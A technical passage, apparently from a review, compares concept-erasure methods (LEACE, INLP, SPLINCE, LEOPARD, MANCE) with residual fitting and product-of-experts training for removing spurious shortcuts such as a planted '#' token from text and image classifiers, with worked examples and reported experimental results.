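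The main experiment by He, Li and colleagues concerns a well-known shortcut in medicine. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest tube, and classifiers trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead. The data are 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. A tube is visible in 1,423, and 1,253 of these also show a collapsed lung. The researchers represented the images with RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, and erased the tube concept from the representations.

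They also tested a variant, TC-LEACE, which requires only that the tube be linearly unpredictable among patients with the same diagnosis. In the invented example, TC-LEACE would delete z and leave m at any ρ below 1, because m and z are independent once y is fixed. All figures in the table are AUROCs.

| Task | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier for collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
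| Neural network for collapsed lung | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Linear prediction of the tube, given the diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Best prediction of the tube, given the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made the linear classifier much worse, in the pattern expected from the invented example. The AUROC for telling a collapsed lung with a tube from a normal image without one fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. For collapsed lungs without a tube, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. The neural network's performance fell little, because most of the information about the diagnosis remained in non-linear form, as did much of the information about the tube.

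TC-LEACE avoids most of the loss and protects about equally well against someone who knows the diagnosis. Conditioning on the diagnosis seems the better aim for removing a shortcut, because even a classifier that uses only the stable features will give higher scores to patients with tubes, who more often have a collapsed lung. But TC-LEACE needs labels for both the shortcut and the task, and examples of every combination. Only 170 X-rays show a tube without a collapsed lung, so it must estimate one of its directions in a 768-dimensional space from about 100 of them. On the CelebA photographs, it helped noticeably only where the two attributes were strongly correlated, and the improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

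### Probes that use the wrong features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, had already criticised INLP on different grounds. The invented example assumes that the first probe finds the right direction, and they argue that one can't count on this even in the most favourable circumstances. Their argument has these premises:

1. The representation keeps task features and concept features in separate dimensions.
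2. The concept features alone are enough for a linear probe to predict the concept perfectly.
3. Consider a clean probe that uses only the concept features, and take the examples closest to its boundary. In these examples, the task features also predict the concept.
4. Training finds the boundary with the largest margin, that is, the largest distance to the closest examples. Logistic regression tends towards this boundary if it trains for long enough on data that a linear classifier can separate.

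The probe will therefore give some weight to the task features. This does not improve its accuracy, because the clean probe is already perfect, but it does increase the margin.

Suppose the first coordinate of each point is the task feature and the second is the concept feature, and that the data contain the points (1, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 3), which have the concept, and (−1, −1), (−1, −3) and (1, −3), which don't. A clean probe uses only the second coordinate, and the closest points are at distance 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights both coordinates equally also classifies every point correctly, but its closest points are at distance 1.41, the largest margin of any linear boundary.

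INLP now deletes the direction (1, 1). The point (1, 3) becomes (−1, 1), so its task feature has changed sign. A classifier that used only the task feature was correct and didn't rely on the shortcut, but it now gets this example wrong because of the example's concept feature. Kumar and colleagues call this mixing. They also prove that if a probe uses only task features, the projection damages those features and leaves the concept intact. Later rounds can't undo the damage in either case, and with enough rounds the representation can shrink to zero.

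Their experiments don't rely on these premises. They started with classifiers that did not use the concept at all, which they obtained by training on examples with only one value of the concept. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on three real tasks and built a fourth, synthetic one on word embeddings:

- whether a hypothesis in MNLI contradicts its premise, with negation words as the concept
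- whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender as the concept
- whether a tweet is positive or negative, with the author's race as the concept
- whether a synthetic sentence contains a number word, with sentence length as the concept.

For each task, they varied the proportion κ of examples in which the label and the concept agree, where 0.5 means no correlation. On MNLI, INLP reduced the clean classifier to random guessing at every κ except 0.5. On the two Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60%. On the synthetic task, it fell to 50% at every κ, and faster when the correlation was stronger.

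Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. On the synthetic task with κ = 0.8, the classifier's accuracy started to drop in about the seventh round. By then, the projection had made a clean classifier depend on the concept, and changing the length of a sentence changed the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before INLP started.

Kumar and colleagues found similar failures in adversarial training, which trains the representation and the classifier together while penalising the representation if a probe can predict the concept from it. On MNLI, this reduced the classifier's dependence on negation but left it well above zero, and on the Twitter tasks it did not significantly reduce dependence on the concept. When they started with a clean classifier, adversarial training again made it depend on the concept.

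These results are evidence against methods that rely on probes, and the INLP results are for classifiers that stay fixed during the projection. LEACE doesn't train a probe, and it removes only one direction for a concept with two values, so it can't gradually destroy the whole representation. But it mixes task and concept features when the two are correlated, since m − ρz is such a mixture. Kumar and colleagues propose a sanity check that a clean classifier should stay clean, so this is a good test for LEACE too.

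### Keeping the covariance with the label

A natural reply is to protect the information about the label explicitly. SPLINCE, by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, does this by adding a second condition to LEACE's. If P is the matrix of the projection, it requires

P · Cov(x, z) = 0 and P · Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y).

The first condition gives linear guardedness, and the second preserves the representations' covariance with the label. Among the projections that satisfy both, SPLINCE chooses the one that changes the representations least. When the label and the concept are both binary, such a projection exists unless their covariances with the representations point in the same direction.

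In the invented example, m − ρz is the only feature that meets the first condition, so SPLINCE can't recover m. It replaces m with (m − ρz) / (1 − ρ²), whose covariance with y is 1. At ρ = 0.9, this multiplies both the feature and the noise by about 5.3. The scaling makes the feature easier to use but adds no information.

Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that all projections that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions if one then refits a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). SPLINCE and LEACE are equivalent in that case. Consistent with this, the results of refitted linear classifiers in the X-ray experiments differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods.

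SPLINCE can help if the refitted classifier has a penalty on its weights, because it lets the classifier use the label information with smaller weights. Holstege and colleagues tested this with BERT, distinguishing professors from other people in the biographies, with gender as the concept. They varied how strongly gender and occupation were correlated in the training data and tested on data without the correlation. As the correlation increased, SPLINCE did better than LEACE, both overall and for the worst-off combination of gender and occupation.

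It can also help when nobody refits the later weights, as is usual with a large language model. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models the beginnings of sentences about people with various jobs and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each job had one score for how stereotypically male it is ("plumber" is high, "nurse" low) and another for whether the word itself indicates a man ("waiter" as opposed to "waitress"). They aimed to remove the effect of the first score and keep that of the second. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" against "she" are multiplied when a score rises by one unit, so a factor of 1 means no effect.

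| Model | Score | No erasure | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Meaning | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meaning | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods remove almost all of the stereotype's effect, leaving a slight effect in the opposite direction. LEACE also weakens the effect of the word's meaning, particularly in Llama 3. SPLINCE preserves more of that effect in Llama 3 and strengthens it in Llama 2, so it does not simply restore the original behaviour. All these projections were applied at the last layer. In middle layers, SPLINCE sometimes fails because preserving the covariance with the label can require large changes to the representations.

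### Removing the concept non-linearly

Non-linear classifiers may still recover a concept from representations that are linearly guarded. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) tries to prevent this with LEOPARD, a method that looks for a projection that makes the whole distribution of representations, not just the average, the same for each value of the concept. It trains the projection to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero only if they are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The version in the table below applies a form of LEACE first, which improves the results.

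Saillenfest and Lemberger tested it on the biographies, using BERT representations, and on tweets labelled by sentiment and by whether they were in African-American English, a stand-in for race in this dataset. They compared it with earlier non-linear methods, including KRaM. They then used small neural networks to predict the erased concept and the task label.

| Data and method | Accuracy for concept | Chance | Accuracy for task |
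|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, no erasure | 99.4% | 53.5% | 80.0% |
| Biographies, LEOPARD with 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 53.5% | 65.5% |
| Biographies, KRaM | 56.4% | 53.5% | 51.4% |
| Tweets, no erasure | 88.0% | 50.0% | 75.8% |
| Tweets, LEOPARD with 15 dimensions | 57.2% | 50.0% | 70.2% |
| Tweets, KRaM | 53.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% |

Non-linear erasure thus nearly works, but it lowers occupation accuracy on the biographies by at least 14 percentage points, far more than LEACE does. The loss on the tweets is much smaller. One likely reason is that gender predicts occupation in the biographies, whereas the tweet dataset has equal numbers of each combination of race and sentiment. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison is not controlled.

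A better non-linear method can't remove the conflict between erasure and correlated labels. He, Li and colleagues extended their proof to perfect erasure, where the representation is statistically independent of the concept. If such a representation still predicts a label correlated with the concept, it must contain information about the concept among examples with the same label.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tries to remove a concept with less damage to other information in the representation. It is based on the hypothesis that the representations of natural texts lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that an edit does less harm if it stays on this surface. The method trains a small neural network to predict the concept and computes, for each representation, the direction of movement that would change the prediction. It estimates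 which directions lie along the surface from the nearest unedited representations, and keeps only that part of the move. It also limits each step to a fraction of the average distance to these neighbours. After every eight rounds it trains a new network, which may find traces of the concept that the previous one missed.

Avitan and colleagues evaluated MANCE in 119 settings, including 13 language models and three textual concepts. They report that adding it to INLP, LEACE or a non-linear method removes more of the concept with little harm to other concepts. Their best variant, which begins with LEACE, removed more than the strongest competing method under the same limits on that harm. But MANCE gives no guarantee against a classifier that detects traces of the concept its own networks miss. It also uses a trained probe to choose its edits. Kumar and colleagues argue that probes pick up correlated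 task features, which is a reason to test MANCE on data where the concept and label are strongly correlated.

### Where erasure is useful

Concept erasure works best when the concept has little to do with the task. For example, a researcher who wants to group news articles by subject may find that the document embeddings group them by newspaper or language instead, both of which are easy to label. If the newspapers cover much the same subjects, erasing information about the newspaper removes little else. But if one of them is a financial daily, newspaper and subject are correlated, and the erasure also removes part of what distinguishes financial news.

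Erasure is also useful when the developer cannot retrain the model but can accept a partial improvement. For example, it reduced the BERT occupation classifier's gender gaps by more than half. The improvement lasts only as long as the classifier remains unchanged.

Before erasing a shortcut in a training set, a developer can estimate how much LEACE will harm a linear classifier, using a formula that He, Li and colleagues derived. It requires only the correlation between concept and label and the classifier's performance before erasure. On the CelebA photographs, its predictions of the loss in AUROC between examples with different values of the concept were off by about 0.003 on average. For the X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128.

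## Why projection does not remove a shortcut carried by one symbol

The "#" in the film-review example is a single entry in the model's vocabulary with its own vector, whereas gender affects how people use thousands of words. A model can use "#" as a shortcut whenever it can distinguish its vector from all the others.

Gender debiasing leaves the shortcut available, which may seem obvious because "#" has nothing to do with gender. Much of the reasoning also applies when the developer removes a direction that is associated with the symbol.

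### The argument from distinct tokens

The argument is a reconstruction from several sources, not a published proof. It has three premises:

1. Removing a direction g gives two tokens the same vector only if their original vectors differ exactly along g.
2. No other token's vector differs from that of "#" exactly along the gender direction, so "#" stays distinguishable from every other token after gender debiasing.
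3. If a network could learn to detect "#" before the projection, it can also learn to do so afterwards.

Projecting out a direction g removes only the g component of the difference between two vectors, so the vectors become identical only if they differed in no other component. Suppose, for example, that g = (1, 0, 0), "#" = (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) and "the" = (0.1, 0.3, 0.8). Projection changes "#" to (0, 0.9, 0.1) and "the" to (0, 0.3, 0.8), and the distance between them falls only from 0.927 to 0.922. Only a token at (t, 0.9, 0.1), for some number t, would end up in the same place as "#".

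*The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) comes close to stating this premise. It argues that reducing word vectors from 300 dimensions to 299 should have little effect on what they can express, and that projection preserves the other differences between words. It also predicts that "he" and "she" will be almost identical afterwards, because they differ in little besides gender. Projection can therefore make two tokens nearly identical, but only if they differ mainly along the removed direction.

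The second premise depends on the particular embedding, and a developer can check it by comparing the projected vectors. An exact match is extremely unlikely because the vectors have hundreds of continuous coordinates. This is also true of strong debiasing, a variant in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) that projects every word in the vocabulary, including "he" and "she". If the method also rescales the vectors to length 1, two tokens merge when their projected vectors point in the same direction, which is hardly more likely than an exact match.

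An example for the third premise is a detector that subtracts a vector's third coordinate from its second. It gives 0.8 for "#" and −0.5 for "the" both before and after the projection, because it ignores the first coordinate. With a real vocabulary, "#" has a different component from every other token along almost any direction. A few artificial neurons can then output 1 for the component of "#" and 0 for those of all other tokens.

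A theorem about transformers supports the same conclusion. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a decoder-only transformer (the type behind most current language models) almost surely gives different texts different vectors at the last token. For any two texts, the squared distance between these vectors is a smooth function of the model's parameters, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or only on a set with zero volume. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one choice of parameters gives the two texts different vectors. A randomly initialised model therefore gives them different vectors with probability one, and this remains true after any finite number of ordinary gradient steps.

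One exception they mention is a model in which two tokens have exactly the same embedding, the case described in the first premise. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two texts with the same vector. They also recovered input texts exactly from the vectors at all positions of a layer by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem to the model's output probabilities, but notes that real models use finite-precision numbers.

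The theorem doesn't strictly prove the third premise, because it assumes randomly drawn parameters, and a random draw would never produce an embedding table with one direction missing. Nor does it establish how large the difference between two vectors is, or whether the model uses that difference.

### Removing the symbol's own embedding

Suppose the developer knows about "#" and wants to remove a direction specific to it. The usual way to find a gender direction is to take the difference between words with opposite meanings. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) points out that suitable pairs don't exist for every bias. "#" has no opposite, so the obvious alternative is to project out the embedding of "#" itself.

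In the example, projection changes "#" to (0, 0, 0) and "the" to about (0.01, −0.09, 0.76). "#" is now the only token with a zero vector, unless another token's vector was an exact multiple of the original vector for "#". A model that reads the text token by token can learn to recognise a zero vector as easily as any other.

The symbol also still occupies a position, so every other word in the review comes one position later than it would without "#". In a transformer that adds a position vector to each embedding, the first position of a "#" review contains only the position vector, which no ordinary word produces. In models that handle position differently, the symbol's zero vector can still receive some of the attention that would otherwise go to other words.

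The result is different if the classifier sees only the average of the word vectors. Suppose a review has n other words, whose projected vectors average a. With "#" in front, the average is

n/(n + 1) · a.

Adding "#" to a review of 199 words thus shortens the average by 0.5% without changing its direction. A linear classifier with weights w and constant b gives a review with average a the score w·a + b. Adding "#" shrinks w·a by 0.5% and leaves b unchanged. This moves the scores of both positive and negative reviews slightly towards b, so the classifier can hardly use "#" as evidence for the positive label. Before the projection, "#" shifted every average towards the same point, and the classifier could exploit this shift with a large weight in that direction.

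If the developer adds the word vectors instead of averaging them, "#" leaves no trace, because adding a zero vector doesn't change the sum. No classifier, linear or not, can then detect "#" from the sum alone. The argument from distinct tokens therefore depends on what the classifier receives as well as on the embeddings.

### Deleting the token from the text

Deleting "#" from the text before the model reads it removes the shortcut, which projection does not do. "# Great film" and "Great film" become the same input, so every model must give them the same output. *LEACE* cites the general principle behind this, the data processing inequality, by which a model's output can't contain more information about a concept than its input does. Deletion takes the marker's information out of the input, but projection leaves it there, so the inequality gives no protection after projection.

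Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable edit can hide a concept from every non-linear classifier without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. If that process is known, it may be possible to break the causal link between the concept and the text. The "#" is an ideal case because the export software adds it in a known place, and deleting it reverses that step.

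Replacing "#" with a placeholder such as "[removed]" preserves the shortcut if no other reviews contain the placeholder, because it then marks the same reviews that "#" did. Copying the embedding of "the" into the entry for "#" makes the two tokens indistinguishable, but a review that begins "the Great film" is still unusual enough to be recognisable. Deleting "#" leaves other traces of the website, such as its date format, just as deleting gendered words left other cues in the biographies.

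### Projection inside a transformer

A developer could instead apply the projection to the vectors inside a transformer, but attention may already have copied information from "#" to other positions. The first layer multiplies the vector for "#" by learned weights before adding the result to the vectors at those positions. The vector for "Great" can then contain a component that encodes "this text began with #" but may point in a different direction from the original embedding of "#". Projecting out that embedding at the second layer can therefore leave the component in place. In a decoder-only classifier that reads the last token, the shortcut works only if attention carries the information to that token.

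Later layers can also reconstruct information that a projection has removed. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to remove part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, then trained linear probes on the following layers. Removing it from one of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points, compared with 16.57 to 46.39 points for the remaining layers.

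The pattern was different when BERT had to predict masked words. After projection removed part-of-speech information from the second layer, probes on later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common part of speech. This is plausibly because later layers can recover a visible word's part of speech from what the representation still contains about the word, but have only the context for a masked word. Elazar and colleagues also did not apply the projection to BERT's special tokens, which could have carried some of the information forward.

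INLP is an imprecise tool for such experiments. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the comparison with newer methods and found that they removed the target information more precisely. In two of three cases, deleting random directions harmed the model's main task more than INLP did. This weakens conclusions about how much BERT relies on part of speech, but it doesn't account for the recovery in later layers. Concept scrubbing addresses that recovery, but only for linear information.

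### How far "cannot" holds

Projection does work against a single symbol in some settings. A program can label every text that contains "#", so the developer can apply LEACE to a frozen sentence representation and hide the symbol from linear classifiers.

Joshi and colleagues ran a similar test on the "!!" they had added to MNLI hypotheses. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on a subset of the data in which "!!" and the label were independent, then applied INLP to the model's representation of each sentence pair. Removing "!!" had no significant effect on the accuracy of a linear classifier for the task. Removing word overlap took about 300 rounds and caused a large drop in accuracy on non-entailment pairs with high overlap, because finding the right label requires comparing the words of the two sentences.

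A single symbol can thus be easier to erase than a meaningful feature. But this experiment made erasure easier, because the developers knew the symbol, kept the representation fixed and used linear classifiers. They had also removed the symbol's correlation with the label beforehand, which avoids the main drawback of linear erasure.

The table shows whether a classifier trained after the intervention can still detect "#".

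| What the developer removes | What the classifier is | Can it detect "#"? |
|---|---|---|
| The gender direction | A network that reads each word vector | Yes |
| The embedding of "#" | A network that reads each word vector | Yes, as a zero vector |
| The embedding of "#" | A linear classifier on averaged vectors | Barely |
| The embedding of "#" | Any classifier on summed vectors | No |
| The labelled symbol, using LEACE on a frozen sentence representation | A linear classifier | No, on the data used to fit LEACE |
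| The labelled symbol, using LEACE on a frozen sentence representation | A non-linear classifier | Possibly |
| The token "#" from the text | Any model | No |

When the answer is "yes", projection can't guarantee that the network will ignore "#". The network might still ignore it if training favours another feature that is easier to learn or predicts the label better. A projection could also, in principle, make the symbol harder to learn without hiding it, but removing the gender direction is unlikely to do this because it hardly changes the distance between "#" and other tokens.

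How a network represents a symbol depends heavily on how useful the symbol is for predicting the label during training. Joshi and colleagues showed this with sequences of ten symbols, in which the label depended only on whether the first two were identical. They made the presence of the symbol "2" a spurious feature and varied its correlation with the label. As the correlation weakened, "2" became harder to extract from the trained network's representation.

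On MNLI, training on balanced data made "!!" much harder to extract from the model but did not remove it. A linear probe still detected the marker with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 100% after ordinary training on the biased data. A measure of how compactly a probe can encode the feature's labels fell from 47.6 to 10.2. In a separate experiment, a model trained on balanced data performed about equally well on examples with and without "!!", so a model can evidently keep a symbol readable without depending on it.

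### How training changes a token's neighbours

Applying a projection before training also sets only the starting point. If training then changes the model's own weights, it can give a neutral symbol a new meaning. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* by comparing each token's nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning.

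One experiment used Amazon reviews selected so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" in RoBERTa included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "disappointing", "flawed" and "wasted", while "book" had moved close to "perfect" and "remarkable". The classifier could no longer distinguish these two words from words that express an opinion.

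A reference model trained on unbiased data rated the sentiment of each token's 100 nearest neighbours. A token's spurious score is the average change in these ratings between its neighbours before training and those after it. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the biased reviews and 0.09 after training on unbiased ones. "Film", which was not tied to a label, scored 0.03 in both cases.

The proposed remedy, NFL ("doN't Forget your Language"), restricts how far fine-tuning can change the pretrained model. Its variants keep the model frozen, penalise changes to the model's outputs or parameters, or train only the classifier and additional prompt vectors. The second column of results covers reviews from the unbiased data that contain at least one of the two planted words.

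| Training method | Accuracy on biased test data | Accuracy without the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Frozen model | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Penalty on changed outputs | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Penalty on changed parameters | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Prompt vectors only | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unbiased data | 94.8% | 95.6% |

Keeping tokens near their original neighbours helps, but the classifier on the frozen model still lost about 12 points when the correlation disappeared, even though "movie" could not move. A shortcut can therefore work without the token moving towards words of praise or criticism.

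Chew and colleagues also used the spurious score to search for unknown spurious tokens, with the potentially biased model itself as the reference. Human annotators agreed that 40% to 60% of the top ten or twenty candidates were spurious, depending on the dataset. Such a search could help a developer find and delete a marker like "#". But automatic deletion would be risky, because the confirmed list for one set of film reviews includes "not", which a sentiment classifier needs.

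### A prefix that models use without entanglement

If the trouble came only from the symbol moving close to the label words, keeping the two apart should solve it. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a paper from the student workshop of the ACL conference, provides a test. Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, two small language models, on film reviews from the SST-2 dataset with two planted shortcuts:

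- Capitalisation: negative reviews are in capital letters and positive ones in lower case.
- Speaker prefix: positive reviews begin with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".

For each layer, Singh trained one linear probe to predict sentiment and another to predict the shortcut. Singh measured entanglement as the absolute cosine between the two probes' weight vectors, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. Singh hypothesised that a shortcut does the most harm when the two directions align.

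The experiments varied the proportion of training reviews with the shortcut and compared accuracy on test reviews that all had it with accuracy on clean ones. When 99% of the training reviews had the shortcut, Llama's accuracy was lower on clean reviews by about 51 points for capitalisation and 30 for the prefix. Gemma's gaps were about 39 and 15 points. A 30-point gap means that Llama got at most 70% of clean reviews right after training with the prefix, compared with 93.2% after training without a shortcut in the capitalisation experiment.

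A second set of runs used 10,000 training examples instead of 2,000. The final cosine for the prefix was 0.0072 in Llama and 0.0085 in Gemma, so the directions were almost exactly at right angles, and the prefix was perfectly or almost perfectly decodable. The gaps were 14.0 and 11.5 points, smaller than in the first experiments but still considerable. The near-zero cosines and Llama's 30-point gap come from different runs. Plots of the deeper layers in the prefix experiments show cosines of roughly 0.1.

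A classifier can use both the task and the shortcut even when their directions are separate. Suppose the sentiment probe reads the first coordinate of a representation and the shortcut probe reads the second. Their cosine is 0, but a classifier with weights (1, 1) adds the two coordinates. If a mildly negative review contributes −1 and its "Speaker 1:" prefix contributes +2, the total is +1 and the classifier labels the review positive. Singh treats the prefix as a comparatively harmless case, in which the shortcut is present but separate from the task, but the results fit a reading in which the classifier uses both.

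The loss of accuracy on clean reviews is a better measure of harm than the gap, because not all of the gap reflects damage. A model that gets 93% of clean reviews right and uses the prefix to answer the remaining 7% has a gap of 7 points without having become any worse at sentiment analysis.

Singh also added a penalty to the training objective that discourages correlation between the sentiment and shortcut components of the last layer's representations. For the prefix, the penalty made no meaningful difference to accuracy on clean reviews, which went from 86.0% to 85.8% in Llama and from 88.2% to 88.0% in Gemma. One would expect this if the classifier adds up two separate signals, since there would be almost no overlap for the penalty to reduce. The penalty isn't a projection, and Singh did not test whether projecting out the prefix direction would have worked better.

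Singh reports that the penalty improved accuracy without the shortcut in both models, for capitalisation and for word overlap in MNLI. These positive results need more caution because all four improvements are exactly 10.0 percentage points, for example from 69.6% to 79.6% and from 81.3% to 91.3%. Identical gains are very unlikely in independent training runs, and the paper doesn't explain them.

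The main experiments also use a single random seed. An appendix shows plots for three more seeds, labelled "illustrative", but none for the comparison of training methods. The claim that the penalty helps with entangled shortcuts therefore needs replication, as does the exact size of the prefix gaps. The existence of these gaps is consistent with the other experiments in which language models learned to rely on a planted token.

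## Residual fitting as training against a hypothesised bias

Residual fitting, the training-based alternative to projection, changes how strongly each training example affects the classifier. The developer needs only a rough idea of where the spurious feature lies. For "#", it would be enough to guess that the first token of a review predicts the label too well.

The version by He and colleagues, DRiFt ("Debias by Residual Fitting"), has five steps:

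1. Choose insufficient features I(x), a part or summary of the input that should not be enough to solve the task. For NLI, this could be the hypothesis without the premise, or the words of both sentences without their order.
2. Train a biased model to predict the label from I(x). It outputs a score for each label, f_s(I(x)).
3. Freeze the biased model.
4. Train the debiased model, which reads the whole input. Add its scores f_d(x) to those of the biased model, and compute the usual loss on the sum.
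5. Discard the biased model. At test time, f_d(x) alone determines the label.

If a model can predict the label without seeing the premise, the dataset is probably biased. In step 4, only the sum of the scores has to be right. When the biased model already gives "contradiction" a high score because the hypothesis contains "not", the debiased model has little to add. It learns the residual, which is the best total score minus the biased model's score.

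The biased model adds no computation at test time but increases the computation needed for training. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still mentions this drawback.

He et al. had two reasons for not deleting biased features from the representation. The features were entangled with meaning, and Gonen and Goldberg had shown that existing removal methods were insufficient even for gender, which a developer may be sure is irrelevant to the task.

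### How the biased model changes the gradient

A classifier turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Adding scores therefore multiplies probabilities:

p_a(k | x) ∝ p_s(k | I(x)) · p_d(k | x).

Here p_s comes from the biased model, p_d from the debiased model, and p_a from the sum of their scores. Many papers call the method a product of experts because of this formula.

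The loss is −log p_a(y | x), where y is the true label. Each training step raises the debiased model's score for the true label in proportion to 1 − p_a(y | x), and lowers its score for each other label k in proportion to p_a(k | x). Ordinary training follows the same rule with p_d in place of p_a.

Suppose there are three labels and the first is correct. The biased model outputs p_s = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), and the debiased model outputs p_d = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Multiplying these label by label gives 0.54, 0.01 and 0.01, so the combined probability of the true label is 0.54/0.56, or about 0.96. The gradient on its score is then about 0.04, compared with 0.4 in ordinary training.

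If the second label is correct instead, its combined probability is 0.02, so the gradient is 0.98, compared with 0.8 in ordinary training. Examples that fit the hypothesised bias therefore lose most of their influence, while exceptions gain a little.

At one extreme, I(x) doesn't help the biased model, which gives every label the same probability, so p_a equals p_d and training proceeds as usual. At the other, the biased model gives the true label a probability of 1. Then p_a(y | x) is also 1, and the debiased model learns nothing from the example. If this happens on every training example, the debiased model learns nothing from training.

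He and colleagues also write the objective for one example as

log p_d(y | x) − log Σₖ p_s(k | I(x)) · p_d(k | x),

leaving out a constant. The first term is the objective of ordinary training. The second penalises the debiased model for giving high probabilities to the same labels as the biased model. Training converges more slowly with this objective, so they trained BERT for eight passes through the data instead of four.

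### When residual fitting is exactly right

Under certain conditions, the debiased model learns exactly the relation between the stable features and the label. As before, let b(x) be the biased features and g(x) the stable ones, and assume that they are independent given the label. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) ∝ p(y) · p(b(x) | y) · p(g(x) | y) ∝ p(y | b(x)) · p(y | g(x)) / p(y).

With enough data and a flexible enough model, training makes p_a equal to p(y | x). The debiased model must then satisfy p_d ∝ p(y | x) / p_s, the optimum that Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*. If the biased model has learned p(y | b(x)) correctly, this gives

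p_d(y | x) ∝ p(y | g(x)) / p(y).

When all labels are equally common, p(y) is a constant and the debiased model outputs p(y | g(x)). Otherwise, its output leaves out the label frequencies, and the developer may need to multiply it by p(y) to restore them.

In the film-review example from the introduction, "#" makes the odds of a positive label 19 to 1, and the wording of one mildly negative review reduces them to 19 to 5. Dividing by the biased model's odds of 19 to 1 gives 1 to 5, or a 17% probability of a positive label, which is correct once "#" stops being informative.

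Residual fitting also solves the invented example in which linear erasure failed. The label y and the shortcut z agreed in 95% of cases, the stable feature was m = y + noise, and erasing z gave 76% accuracy on a shortcut-free test set. The log-odds of the positive label given both features are 2m + z·log 19. A biased model trained only on z learns z·log 19, which leaves 2m for the debiased model. The debiased model therefore uses m alone and reaches 84% accuracy on the same test set.

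Independence is plausible for "#", since the export software adds it regardless of what the review says. It is much less plausible for "not", which is part of the meaning that g(x) should capture. The guarantee is therefore more likely to hold for an arbitrary symbol than for the negation words that motivated the method.

### When the features are not independent

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, proposed the same product at about the same time and tested what happens when independence fails. They put "0", "1" or "2" before the hypotheses in MNLI, with each token standing for one label, and gave their biased model only this token. There were three versions of the training data:

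- Indicator: the token matches the label in 80% of examples.
- Excluder: the token matches the label in only 3% of examples, so it usually rules out one label.
- Dependent: in 80% of examples, the first token matches the label with 90% probability and the hypothesis ends in "0". In the rest, the first token is random and the hypothesis ends in "1".

In the Dependent data, the last token reveals whether the first one is reliable, but the biased model does not see the last token. On average, the first token matches the label about 79% of the time, so the biased model gives the matching label a probability of 0.79 and the other two 0.11 each. If a hypothesis ends in "1" and offers no other evidence, each label should get one third. To bring the product of the two models to one third each, the debiased model has to give the matching label about 6% and the others 47% each, so it learns the opposite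 shortcut.

Clark and colleagues observed a milder version of this. When the last token was "1", the debiased model gave the label indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model.

Their remedy, Learned-Mixin, lets the debiased model decide how much weight the biased model gets on each example:

p_a ∝ p_d · p_s^w(x), with w(x) ≥ 0.

A weight of 1 gives the plain product, and a weight of 0 removes the biased model from it. On the Dependent data, the weight was close to 0 when the last token was "1" and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The average probability of the indicated label became 34.5%, close to the correct value.

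The table shows accuracy on test data with random first tokens. The classifier was a type of recurrent network that predates BERT. The reweighting method multiplies each example's loss by 1 − p_s(y).

| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Plain product | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
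| Learned-Mixin | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Ordinary training on data with random tokens | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

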